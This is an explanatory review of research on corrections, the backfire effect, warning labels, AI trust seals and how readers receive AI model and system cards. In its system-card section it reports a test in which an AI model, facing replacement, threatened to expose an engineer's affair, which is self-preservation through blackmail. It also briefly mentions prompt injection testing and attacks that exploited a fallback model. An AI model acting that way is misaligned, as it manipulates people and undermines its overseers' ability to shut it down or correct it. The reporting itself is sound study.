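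In 2005, 130 students read about President George W. Bush's defence of the Iraq war. The correction described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. In 2006, 197 students read about Iraq again, Bush's claim that tax cuts had increased government revenue, and Democrats' claim that Bush had banned stem cell research. Two of the corrections backfired among conservatives.

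| Share agreeing with the claim | No correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had the weapons, 2005: conservatives (33) | 32% | 64% |
| Iraq had the weapons, 2005: everyone else (97) | 22% | 13% |
| Tax cuts raised revenue, 2006: conservatives (60) | 36% | 67% |
| Tax cuts raised revenue, 2006: everyone else (136) | 31% | 28% |

The Iraq result came from only 33 conservatives and did not recur in 2006, when the correction made conservatives more likely to accept that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. The stem cell correction failed to persuade liberals but did not strengthen their belief in the false claim. Another experiment, on a claim in a Michael Moore film, found no significant effect.

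Distrust of the news source does not seem to explain the two reversals. In 2006, Nyhan and Reifler attributed the articles to the *New York Times* or Fox News, and the name made no measurable difference. They thought, however, that a name at the top of the page might have been too subtle. They also argued that students who simply distrusted the media should have ignored the correction, as the updating rule would predict. They suggested instead that conservatives argued against the unwelcome facts so vigorously that they ended up with more reasons for their original opinion.

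Larger studies have mostly failed to find the effect. Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 issues, chosen to include polarised subjects where backfire seemed most likely, and none of the corrections backfired. Nyhan and Reifler later worked with them to test a correction of a statement by Donald Trump about crime. The correction reduced false beliefs among supporters of both candidates in the 2016 election. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, concluded that such effects are "extremely rare in practice".

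Researchers also worried that a correction might backfire by repeating a false claim and making it feel familiar. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* reports that later studies failed to replicate this effect. According to the review *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, repeating a false claim without clearly marking it as false still carries a risk.

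### A dispute over the average

The most prominent recent dispute concerns a 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, which combined 245 effects from 75 studies of corrections to false claims about science. They concluded that the corrections were, on average, unsuccessful (0.11 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Butler, DeGutis and colleagues replied that this figure pooled two different things.

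One was the *correction effect*, how much a correction reduces belief in a false claim. The other was *misinformation persistence*, how much of the false claim's influence remains afterwards, which Chan and Albarracín entered with a minus sign. Suppose a false story raises belief in a claim by 1 SD and a correction then lowers it by 0.4 SD. The correction effect is 0.4 and the persistence is 0.6, entered as −0.6, so their average is −0.1. A reader could mistake that for backfire, even though the correction reduced belief in the claim.

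Chan and Albarracin (2025), replying to Butler and colleagues, defended the pooling because only 28% of the experiments reported both effects. They also said they had never suggested that corrections did nothing, and they estimate the correction effect alone at 0.39 SD (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). Both sides therefore agree that corrections work on average rather than backfire.

The true average may be lower than 0.39. Chan and Albarracin found signs that researchers had not published studies in which corrections failed, and some of the missing results could be backfires. This is less of a concern for Wood and Porter's work, because they reported their results on 52 issues together. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, reported on a 2026 meta-analysis of about 28,000 people, which found that fact-checking and offering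 alternative explanations modestly reduced conspiracy beliefs.

Diego Reinero and colleagues found that corrections between supporters of rival parties sometimes backfired, although people updated in the right direction on average. Annie Duke, one of the researchers, writes that fact-checks from members of the other party were 52% more likely to backfire. In the abstract, which Nieman Lab quotes, the researchers accept that an overall backfire effect seems uncommon.

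The 52% figure is a relative increase, so its importance depends on how often backfire happens at all. If corrections from one's own side backfired for 10% of people, corrections from the other side would backfire for about 15%. Part of the difference could also arise because corrections from the other side are less persuasive. People's ratings of a claim vary a little by chance, so when a correction has a smaller effect, more ratings will end up higher than they started. Still, backfire is probably most likely when the endorser belongs to a rival party.

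### Warning labels from distrusted fact-checkers

A warning label on a social media post is more like a safety seal than a news article is, because an outside body attaches a short verdict to something it did not make. Cameron Martel and David Rand of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether these labels work on people who distrust the fact-checkers who issue them. They published their article in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024, and *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, summarises it.

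In the first survey, 1,000 people answered eight questions about their trust in fact-checkers. People further to the political right trusted fact-checkers less. This partisan gap was wider among people who knew more about the news and scored higher on analytic thinking, so simple ignorance of what fact-checkers do does not seem to explain it.

Martel and Rand then ran 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans, ten on belief and eleven on sharing. Participants saw a mix of true and false headlines. One group saw warning labels on most of the false ones, and a control group saw no labels.

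| Reduction compared with the control group | All participants | People with low trust in fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the labelled false headlines | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Willingness to share them | 24.6% | 16.7% |

Distrust cut the labels' effect on belief by about half and their effect on sharing by about a third, but the labels still worked better on distrustful people than no label would have.

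Martel and Rand offer five possible reasons why people heed a fact-checker they say they distrust. They may accept one verdict while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general. They may fear that sharing something marked as false will hurt their reputation, which would explain why the effect on sharing held up better than the effect on belief. Some Republicans may overstate their distrust to show loyalty to their party. Others may trust fact-checkers' skill but doubt how they choose which headlines to check. Finally, a label may prompt people to look at a headline more carefully and notice other signs that it is false.

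The last explanation would not carry over easily to a certificate. Someone who sees a warning can reread the headline and judge it themselves, but hardly any buyers of an AI system can inspect it. The doubt about how fact-checkers choose headlines could apply to certificates too. Sceptics might accept that an auditor tested a system competently and still suspect that the developer submitted only the systems it expected to pass.

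These experiments tested only warning labels, so they provide better support for publishing failed audits than for issuing safety certificates, which signal approval.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, tested labels that stated the fact-checker's politics. In April 2024, they showed political headlines, formatted as Facebook posts, to 110 liberal and 106 conservative Americans. The false headlines carried a warning from a "Blue Fact-Checker", a warning from a "Red Fact-Checker", or no warning. Both kinds of warning reduced belief in the false headlines and did not backfire.

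Conservatives responded particularly strongly when a liberal fact-checker debunked a headline that favoured liberals, as Young and de-Wit's results would suggest. The experiment had only 216 participants, though, so it could have missed a small reversal in a subgroup. Lee and colleagues used only false headlines that both left-leaning and right- or centre-leaning organisations had debunked, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when partisan fact-checkers disagree.

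Evidence on who should issue a warning is mixed, according to *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024). One experiment it reviews, by Waheeb Yaqub and colleagues, found that labels from fact-checkers deterred sharing more than labels from news media, the public or AI.

### Telling people that climate scientists agree

Statements about scientific consensus come even closer to an endorsement, since they ask people to accept a claim because experts do. Roughly 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and most people guess lower. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether giving people the real figure changes their minds, with a sample of 10,527 adults on six continents in July and August 2023.

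Participants believed they were taking a survey about news topics. They first guessed what share of climate scientists agree. One group then read that the figure is 97%. A second group read the same figure and that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. A control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing twice a day. After a distracting question about the film *Dune 2*, everyone guessed again and answered questions about their own views. The table shows the effects of the 97% climate message alone, compared with the control message.

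| Outcome | Effect, in SD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Belief that humans are the cause | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for more public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

The message clearly taught people what scientists think, but it only slightly changed their own beliefs and had no measurable effect on their support for action. An AI certificate might have similar effects. Residents could correctly remember that an auditor had passed the emergency-call system, yet become hardly more confident that it was safe. A survey that measured only whether they understood the certificate would overstate its success.

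The message did not backfire among sceptics. People with less trust in climate scientists revised their guesses more than people with more trust, and there was weak evidence that right-leaning people revised theirs more than left-leaning people. Both groups had started with lower guesses, so they had more room to revise them upward. Among people who started from the same guess, such as 75%, those on the left were likely to revise it more. The message was therefore somewhat less persuasive to the right, but it still narrowed the gap between the camps.

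## Trust labels on AI products in experiments

In several experiments, seals on AI products raised people's ratings by more than a tenth of a standard deviation, but in others they had little or no effect. By comparison, telling people that climate scientists agree changed their own beliefs about climate change by a tenth of a standard deviation at most. Most of the AI products were imaginary, and few researchers checked whether people who distrusted the issuer reacted differently from everyone else.

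### A Swiss label, before and after

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, used the Digital Trust Label, a real seal that a Swiss non-profit foundation had developed for digital services in general. At a company's request, outside auditors check its service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and an independent committee reviews their report. The label lasts three years, with two more audits in that time.

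The researchers surveyed a sample of 302 Swiss adults that matched the census on age and gender. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it. They then read about the label and rated the same two systems again as if both had earned it.

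| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Without label | With label | Rise, in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes: trust | 49 | 58 | 0.30 |
| High stakes: willingness to use | 53 | 61 | 0.26 |
| Low stakes: trust | 67 | 73 | 0.27 |
| Low stakes: willingness to use | 72 | 76 | 0.18 |

Scharowski and colleagues report larger effects, 0.27 to 0.51, because they divide each rise by how much the changes varied between people. The last column instead divides it by how much the original ratings varied, which is closer to the measure most of the other experiments use. The label helped most where people were most doubtful. Among those who chose hiring, willingness to use the AI rose from 36 to 64, while for price comparison it rose only from 75 to 80.

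The design probably inflated these gains. Everyone rated the same systems before and after being introduced to the label, so some people may have given higher ratings the second time because they thought the researchers expected it. The study had no comparison group that rated the systems twice without hearing about the label, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from being asked again. The label's owner also contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample's cost, although the researchers designed and analysed the study independently.

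Some of the extra trust may also have been unjustified. The label's criteria include encryption and keeping a service running, but not how often an AI diagnosis is right. In interviews with 12 other people, some noticed this gap and worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Eleven of the 12 said the security criterion meant what they had expected, but only two said so about "fair user interaction". In the survey, 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

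### Comparing people who saw different versions

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that compared separate groups, which avoids the problem of asking people twice. In the first two, participants imagined applying to a company that used an AI system called MyJob to choose whom to interview. Some saw an invented "trustworthy AI" label and an explanation of it, and others saw no label. All of them then rated the system on seven-point scales.

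In a study of 128 people, those who saw the label were 1.1 points more willing to use the system. In a second study, of 232 people, a plain label raised willingness by 2.2 points, and a label that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5. The researchers recruited both samples through social media and direct messages, and most participants were young graduates living in Germany. Their third study used 846 people who matched the British population on age, gender and ethnicity, and the label raised willingness by only 0.64 points, or about 0.43 SD. This is still a sizeable effect, and it is the most reliable of the three estimates because the sample was the largest and most representative.

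The British study also compared high-stakes systems, for job and university applications, with low-stakes ones that recommended music and television series. The label's effect did not depend on the stakes. Scharowski and colleagues had found larger gains for high-stakes uses, but their participants had rated the low-stakes ones higher to begin with, which left less room to rise.

### Products left without a label

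In the British study, each person rated two systems. Half of the participants saw one labelled and one unlabelled system, and the rest saw two unlabelled systems. Everyone read that some AI systems had earned a label, and each unlabelled system came with a statement that it had not received one. The researchers could therefore test whether a labelled system changed opinions of an unlabelled one.

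| Average rating, 1 to 7 | People who saw one labelled system | People who saw no labelled system |
|---|---|---|
| First system (labelled only for the left-hand group): competence | 5.06 | 4.27 |
| First system: intention to use | 4.04 | 3.40 |
| Second system (unlabelled for everyone): competence | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Second system: intention to use | 3.03 | 3.32 |

Ratings of the unlabelled system fell by about 0.3 points on both measures, or a little over 0.2 SD. Intention to use it fell almost half as much as intention to use the labelled system rose. Ratings of how caring and honest the unlabelled system seemed did not fall significantly. A note in the paper implies that half of the participants saw the unlabelled system first, when they had no labelled system to compare it with. The effect on participants who saw the labelled system first may therefore be larger than the average suggests.

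Whether this loss is justified for the unlabelled product depends on how common the label is. If an issuer gives its label to 60% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, a safe system is half as likely as an unsafe one to lack the label (40% against 80%), and someone who was 50% sure that a system was safe should drop to 33% when the label is missing. If few companies apply, so that only 3% of safe systems and 1% of unsafe ones have the label, its absence should lower the estimate only from 50% to 49.5%. The presence of the label is equally informative in both cases, because safe systems are three times as likely to have it. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that "some" systems had a label, so they could not tell which case applied.

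Real buyers would also see less than these participants did, because product pages rarely say that a product lacks a certificate. Scharowski and colleagues point out that a missing label could mean that a product failed its audit or that nobody audited it. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much a rival's seal would hurt a small developer, unless reporters or competitors draw attention to the missing label.

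### Grades instead of a single seal

A graded label can show buyers that a product did badly. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) tested labels that rated the data security and privacy of imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants as low, intermediate or high. The 102 participants rated each product first without a label and then with one. Trust rose with each level, anxiety fell, and participants were willing to pay more for better-rated products. Worded labels produced more trust than coloured symbols, but the symbols made people willing to pay a larger premium.

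*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) repeated the test with more realistic advertisements. 100 people in Germany and Austria saw product pictures, invented brand logos and, in some cases, slogans. A traffic-light label showed how well each product met seven European Commission criteria for trustworthy AI. Higher ratings again increased trust and interest in using the product. The slogans made no difference, and the labels did not change what people thought of the brands.

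In both experiments, people rated products without a label about the same as products with an intermediate one. A company with a middling product would therefore gain nothing from showing its grade, and a company with a poor product would be worse off. If showing the grade were voluntary, buyers would probably see mostly green ones.

Publishing red grades should help an issuer persuade sceptics, as a record of refusals would, but Pfeuffer's experiments could not test this. Participants knew which criteria the traffic light reflected, but Pfeuffer deliberately did not explain how a product earned each level.

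The 2026 experiment also produced a rare result on people who distrust AI. Before seeing any products, participants answered five questions about their general trust in automated systems. The more trusting they were, the more a green label raised their trust in a product and the more a red one lowered it. Both labels had less effect on people who distrusted AI, which is weaker persuasion rather than message backfire. Trusting people may have lost more trust after a red label because they rated the unlabelled products higher and so had further to drop. But a higher starting point cannot explain their larger gains from a green label, since it leaves less room to rise. Pfeuffer had planned this analysis as exploratory, and the sample was small.

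### Seals that did little

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a publicly registered study, found no general effect of AI trust seals on people's trust in a system. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but understood these least.

An average effect too small to detect could mean that some participants gained trust while others lost it, or that the trusting participants gained a little and everyone else gained nothing, as the updating rule predicts. Participants also differed in their trust in the issuer before the experiment, and people who trust institutions may respond more warmly to reassurance of any kind.

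*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) describes an explanation proposed by Wischnewski's team, called a trust tipping point, in which labels help most with moderately trustworthy systems and do little for systems that people already consider very good or very bad. Scharowski and colleagues' results fit this explanation only partly. The label helped less with price comparison, which people already trusted, but it helped a great deal with hiring, which they did not trust.

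Familiarity with a label may also matter. Fischer and colleagues note that Kim and colleagues at first found no effect of trust labels in online shopping, then found a strong one years later. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) attributes the earlier result to shoppers not understanding or recognising the label. Scharowski's and de Almeida's teams both explained their labels before asking for ratings, but seals on real web pages usually come without an explanation.

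Wording alone seems to have a limited effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judge three situations involving AI in cars. Using "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" did not significantly change their judgements of the situations, but it did make the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. Because the study compared two favourable words, it provides little evidence on whether either is better than no label.

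What people say about a system can also differ from what they do with it. The robo-advisor study concerned certificates for software that manages people's investments. The certificates were based on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The study's full title suggests that such proofs were "irrelevant for subjective end-user trust" but leaves open whether they were "decisive for investment behavior".

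*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on people who discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with its users. Warnings about this tendency, or about its possible effects, lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 SD and trust in its performance by 0.11 SD. They also made participants slightly less likely to say they would return. But the warnings had little effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed participants, and a plain notice that they were talking to an AI changed none of the ratings.

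### When a certified system fails

Most participants in these experiments never used the product. Wischnewski and three other researchers presented a study in April 2026 in which participants used one, according to *Portrait of Magdalena Wischnewski*, a page from RC Trust, the German research centre where Wischnewski works. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, reports that 644 people used an AI system to look for bacterial infestation.

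Before using a system, people trusted it more if it was certified (3.53 versus 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. Once they had used it, the certificate no longer directly affected trust or vigilance, and the system's performance mattered most. When a certified system performed badly, it fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one, and this disappointment was linked to lower trust.

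A certificate can therefore do harm even when no one distrusts the issuer, because it raises expectations that the product may not meet. But with an unreliable system, people who saw the certificate were also better at accepting the system's correct advice. A seal that states the system's known error rate might keep that benefit while preparing users for mistakes.

### Whom people want to award the seal

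Scharowski and colleagues asked their Swiss participants who should award the label. In free-text answers, 49% named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation (NGO) and 5% a company. Their interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they examined.

In *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (2024), Blösser and Weihrauch tested this preference in an experiment with 404 British adults. Each participant judged one type of certifier: the government, an NGO, a commercial firm, or the company itself declaring that it met an industry standard. All participants read that the certifier would apply the same international rules, then rated how far they would approve of it certifying AI for eight decisions, including social housing, predictive policing, medical scans and mortgages. They approved most of the government, and more of non-profit certifiers than for-profit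 ones.

The researchers picked Britain partly because trust in government is low there, so the result doesn't just reflect unusually trusting citizens. It also contrasts with a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, cited by Blösser and Weihrauch, in which respondents trusted the government least of the listed institutions to develop AI. People may want the state to check AI companies but not to develop AI itself.

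But the experiment asked about "the government" in general. After a pilot study, Blösser and Weihrauch removed named examples, such as the accounting firm KPMG, because participants might already have opinions about them. This allowed a cleaner comparison between types of certifier, but it also removed the associations that would make a real certifier's approval unwelcome. A real government seal would come from a particular agency, whose reputation can change as quickly as the CDC's did. The experiment also asked whether participants approved of the certifier, and someone can approve of government audits without trusting a product that has passed one.

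People who work with AI are less united. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, mostly engineers and software developers, and showed them labels modelled on the European Union's energy labels for appliances. Trust depended mainly on how usable a label was and how credible its issuer seemed, but the interviewees disagreed about whether developers should certify themselves or use a third party. One called the label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and five interviewees had previously worked with one of the researchers.

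### What the experiments leave open about distrust

Scharowski and colleagues and de Almeida and colleagues did not report results by political party or trust in the issuer. Blösser and Weihrauch recorded where participants stood between the Conservatives and Labour, but they measured approval of certifiers, so their data cannot show whether a seal lowered anyone's opinion of a product. Wischnewski and colleagues looked at trust in the issuer, and Pfeuffer looked at trust in AI. Both found that seals worked better on more trusting people, but neither result establishes that a seal backfired with distrustful people.

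It is also easy to confuse distrust of a product with distrust of the label's issuer. The people who chose hiring in the Swiss survey were wary of AI, and the label affected them most. But they had little reason to suspect the foundation behind it, which most of them had probably never heard of. Other experiments also gave a hostile audience little reason to object to the issuer. De Almeida and colleagues described their invented label as the work of a specialised foundation and a panel of experts, and Pfeuffer's traffic light had no named issuer.

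The existing samples would also be too small to reliably detect a modest backfire among distrustful people. In the British study of 846 people, about half saw a labelled system and half did not. If a quarter of the participants had distrusted the issuer, each group would have contained about 105 such people. The study would then have had the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop only if it was about 0.4 SD or larger. A backfire of 0.2 SD would probably have gone unnoticed.

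Experiments have not yet tested whether an AI seal causes message backfire among people who distrust its issuer. The averages cannot rule it out, because a rise among most participants could hide a fall among a few.

### An experiment that would test for backfire

A proper test would use an existing AI service that people could try, such as a tool that explains medical letters in plain language, and a label issuer that many of them already distrust. Weeks beforehand, the researchers would ask about party affiliation, trust in several possible issuers and attitudes to AI, so that these questions did not influence answers in the experiment. They would then recruit many people who distrusted the issuer and a similar number who trusted it.

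Participants in both camps would be randomly assigned to one of four groups:

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Control | A description of the service and, separately, of the issuer |
| Risk only | The same, plus the danger that auditors look for in such services |
| Unnamed seal | The same as the risk group, plus a statement that an outside auditor passed the service |
| Named seal | The same as the unnamed seal group, but with the issuer identified as the auditor |

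The risk group provides the comparison that the EPA experiment lacked. If confidence among distrustful people fell in the risk group and stayed low in the named-seal group, the danger would explain the drop. If confidence was even lower in the named-seal group, the seal itself would have backfired. Comparing the two seal groups would show how much of the effect came from the issuer's name.

The researchers would measure belief in the service's safety and trust in the issuer separately. They would also give each participant a few dollars and offer to sell them access to the service, as Gromet and colleagues did with light bulbs. Two weeks later, participants would see a second product with a seal from the same issuer. If the first seal reduced their trust in the issuer, the second should persuade them less.

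Even this design would not show that distrust causes the difference, since people who distrust an issuer may differ from others in many ways. To test whether distrust is the cause, the researchers could truthfully tell a random half of the named-seal group that the developer had paid for the audit. If learning this made the seal less persuasive, the likely reason would be suspicion of the auditor.

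Detecting a drop of 0.1 SD would require about 1,570 distrustful people in each of the four groups, or roughly 6,300 in all. Detecting a drop of 0.2 SD would require about 390 per group, which an online study like Burnitt and colleagues' could recruit.

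## How model cards and system cards are received

Participants in the seal experiments saw a short verdict, often credited to an outside body. The companies behind the best-known AI models mostly publish much longer model cards or system cards. Readers can learn far more about a product from these cards, but the company that sells the product writes them.

### From two pages to several hundred

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers attach a one- or two-page record to each model they release. The researchers, nearly all at Google, were reacting to systems whose faults came to light only after release. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student, had found that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face.

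Their template has nine sections, which cover the model's purpose, data, test results and limits. Developers are supposed to break the results down by group, such as age or skin type, so that a good average cannot hide poor results for some people. In a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs, the researchers warned against using it to judge emotions. In another, they compared two versions of a program that flags abusive comments, the earlier of which had done badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

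Mitchell and colleagues hoped that developers and regulators would use model cards, and that people affected by a model would use its card to seek redress. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than affected people. The clearest evidence that anyone responds to cards also comes from practitioners. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, found that adding cards to 42 models moderately increased their downloads. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that only 17.4% of the cards on the site had a completed section on bias, risks and limitations.

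The largest developers now publish documents that few members of the public would read to the end. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. The two are forms of the same model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos has fewer. In the summary, Anthropic described some test results as mixed and raised its estimate of alignment risk, the danger that the model acts against its makers' intentions, from "very low" to "low".

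Anthropic replaced these models in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, went through the new card section by section. The card covers biological threats, cyberattacks, malicious influence campaigns, and *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. It also includes an assessment of the model's welfare and a report on its capabilities by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Cards still leave a lot out. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Anthropic's June models as undisclosed.

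A card differs from a certificate in that the developer writes it, chooses most of the tests, and reports failures as well as passes, usually without a pass mark. The developer can also change it later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published on 9 June, had a list of corrections two days later. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and recommended outside audits as one of several additional checks.

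### Three readings of a blackmail test

The best-known disclosure in a system card concerns blackmail. It appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company's first to include a detailed assessment of whether a model might act against its makers' intentions. Willison (2025), in *System Card*, writes that the card had 120 pages, nearly three times as many as the card for an earlier Claude model.

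*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes the test, in which Anthropic's testers placed Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails. The emails revealed that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When the testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, it frequently threatened to expose the affair. The testers had designed the scenario to force a choice between accepting shutdown and resorting to manipulation, so the result gives little idea of how often an ordinary user might see such behaviour.

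Goldman wrote that others had called the disclosure "scary" and "crazy" but that the right word was "transparent". Willison, a software developer who comments on AI, found the card useful and entertaining, and recommended it to fans of hard science fiction.

Other readers saw danger in the card. Doug Belshaw, in *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*, took it as a sign that developers do not understand their own systems, which are "exhibiting worrying behaviours". The headline of Nolan (2025), *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, left out the fictional setting, but the summary underneath included it. Goldman reports that some people on social media said the results made users distrust both the model and Anthropic. Such distrust would be endorser backfire if it were widespread, but individual comments cannot show how many people's trust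 changed.

Bæk (2025), writing on a marketing company's blog, argued that the deeper story might be how Anthropic was using "transparency and safety rhetoric" to strengthen its market position.

These readers had the same facts but disagreed about what they revealed about the company. Young and de-Wit's result on biased sources implies that a company should gain credibility by reporting its own product's misconduct. But that works only if the audience thinks the report hurts the company. To someone who takes "dangerous" to mean "powerful", a report of a scheming model looks like advertising. Anthropic could weaken that suspicion by publishing failures that make a model look incompetent as well as alarming.

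### A similar split in 2026

The release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 divided commentators less sharply. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, approved of what Anthropic disclosed. In July, users had complained that Fable 5 seemed less capable, and outside testers had found that a safety filter was passing the hardest tasks to an older model. With the new release, Anthropic put Fable and Mythos in one table, which showed that the safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on a test of computer tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. According to the card, every successful attack in one set of Anthropic's own tests had exploited the older fallback model.

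The anonymous blogger claudenews (2026) was more suspicious of the same release. In *Anthropic's safety story is getting harder to trust*, the blogger called it "a controlled response to pressure" and complained that readers had to take Anthropic's system of restricted access on faith. Anthropic had announced fewer unnecessary interventions by its filters, which the blogger thought might be real progress or a quiet loosening of the safeguards. The post combined the publicity reading with some of the danger reading.

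Both writers have small audiences, so they show that the split can recur, but not how common each view is. Reading the cards closely does not settle the matter either. Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards regularly, titled a section of the November review about an autonomous AI threat model "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

Disclosure can also prompt new complaints. In the June card for Fable 5, Anthropic revealed that it had begun limiting the model's help with building rival AI systems. A commenter in *System Card*, a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, quoted the admission that these limits would "not be visible to the user". Users might never have noticed the limits without the card. Anthropic later explained in its list of corrections that the passage described only the initial version of these safeguards.

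### When the card is late

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later that critics saw this as breaking promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. The card appeared weeks after the model, and Goldman reports that an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a card, saying it was not a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most advanced.

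In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its commitments, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. PauseAI, the activist group that published the letter, argued in a background document that Google had broken the spirit of one commitment by publishing its first safety report almost a month late. It also accused Google of explicitly breaking another by not stating whether governments had taken part in testing, even when reporters asked. Google had added a mention of outside testers to the model card on 28 April but did not name them.

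Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, warned in a statement quoted by TIME of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated such commitments as optional. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had tested its models. But Google gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release. Google's best defence on the missing card is that the pledge to report publicly on a model's capabilities set no deadline.

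Anthropic and Google were criticized by different people for different reasons. Anthropic's card brought alarming headlines within days, and some of the criticism came from people who might use the product. Google's delay mainly angered journalists, campaigners and politicians, and the lawmakers' letter arrived five months after the launch. A company concerned only with its customers' first impressions might conclude that Google's delay did less damage than Anthropic's disclosure. Goldman feared that the backlash against Anthropic would lead other developers to disclose less. The 2026 cards suggest that the largest developers kept reporting problems, though they might have reported more without the backlash.

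### What lay readers do with a list of faults

Researchers do not appear to have tested whether reading a model card, a system card or a developer's list of failed tests changes lay people's trust in the product or its maker. In the closest experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested risk information about chatbots with 500 American adults.

A baseline group of 116 people saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other 384 first read a series of cards about the risks of language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Each card named a risk, showed a health conversation in which the AI gave an inappropriate answer, and explained what was wrong with the answer. Everyone then saw the same five health conversations and answered questions about trust. The table shows the effect of reading the risk cards.

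| Outcome | Effect, in SD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | −0.45 | −0.66 to −0.24 |
| Confidence in deciding when to rely on AI | −0.14 | −0.35 to +0.07 |
| Preference for AI over web search: medical questions | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |
| Preference for AI over web search: living with an impairment | −0.30 | −0.51 to −0.10 |
| Preference for AI over web search: companionship | −0.07 | −0.26 to +0.14 |

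Average trust fell from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and health-specific risks lowered it more than general ones. Only people who had scored well on a short AI knowledge test became more confident about when to use the AI, while those who had scored badly lost the most trust. A list of faults may therefore make inexperienced readers warier without helping them tell good uses from bad ones.

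The cards in this experiment were short, and participants had to spend at least five seconds on each. The researchers based them on published lists of risks common to language models, not on a developer's admissions about its own product. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people think better of a company for being candid.

Other studies found smaller effects on overall trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 British adults to judge an AI system's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. Some had learned beforehand that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the prediction drastically. This warning had no reliable effect on their overall trust in the system. Which images people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how closely their trust in individual predictions matched the system's real performance,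 while what they had read beforehand explained about 3%.

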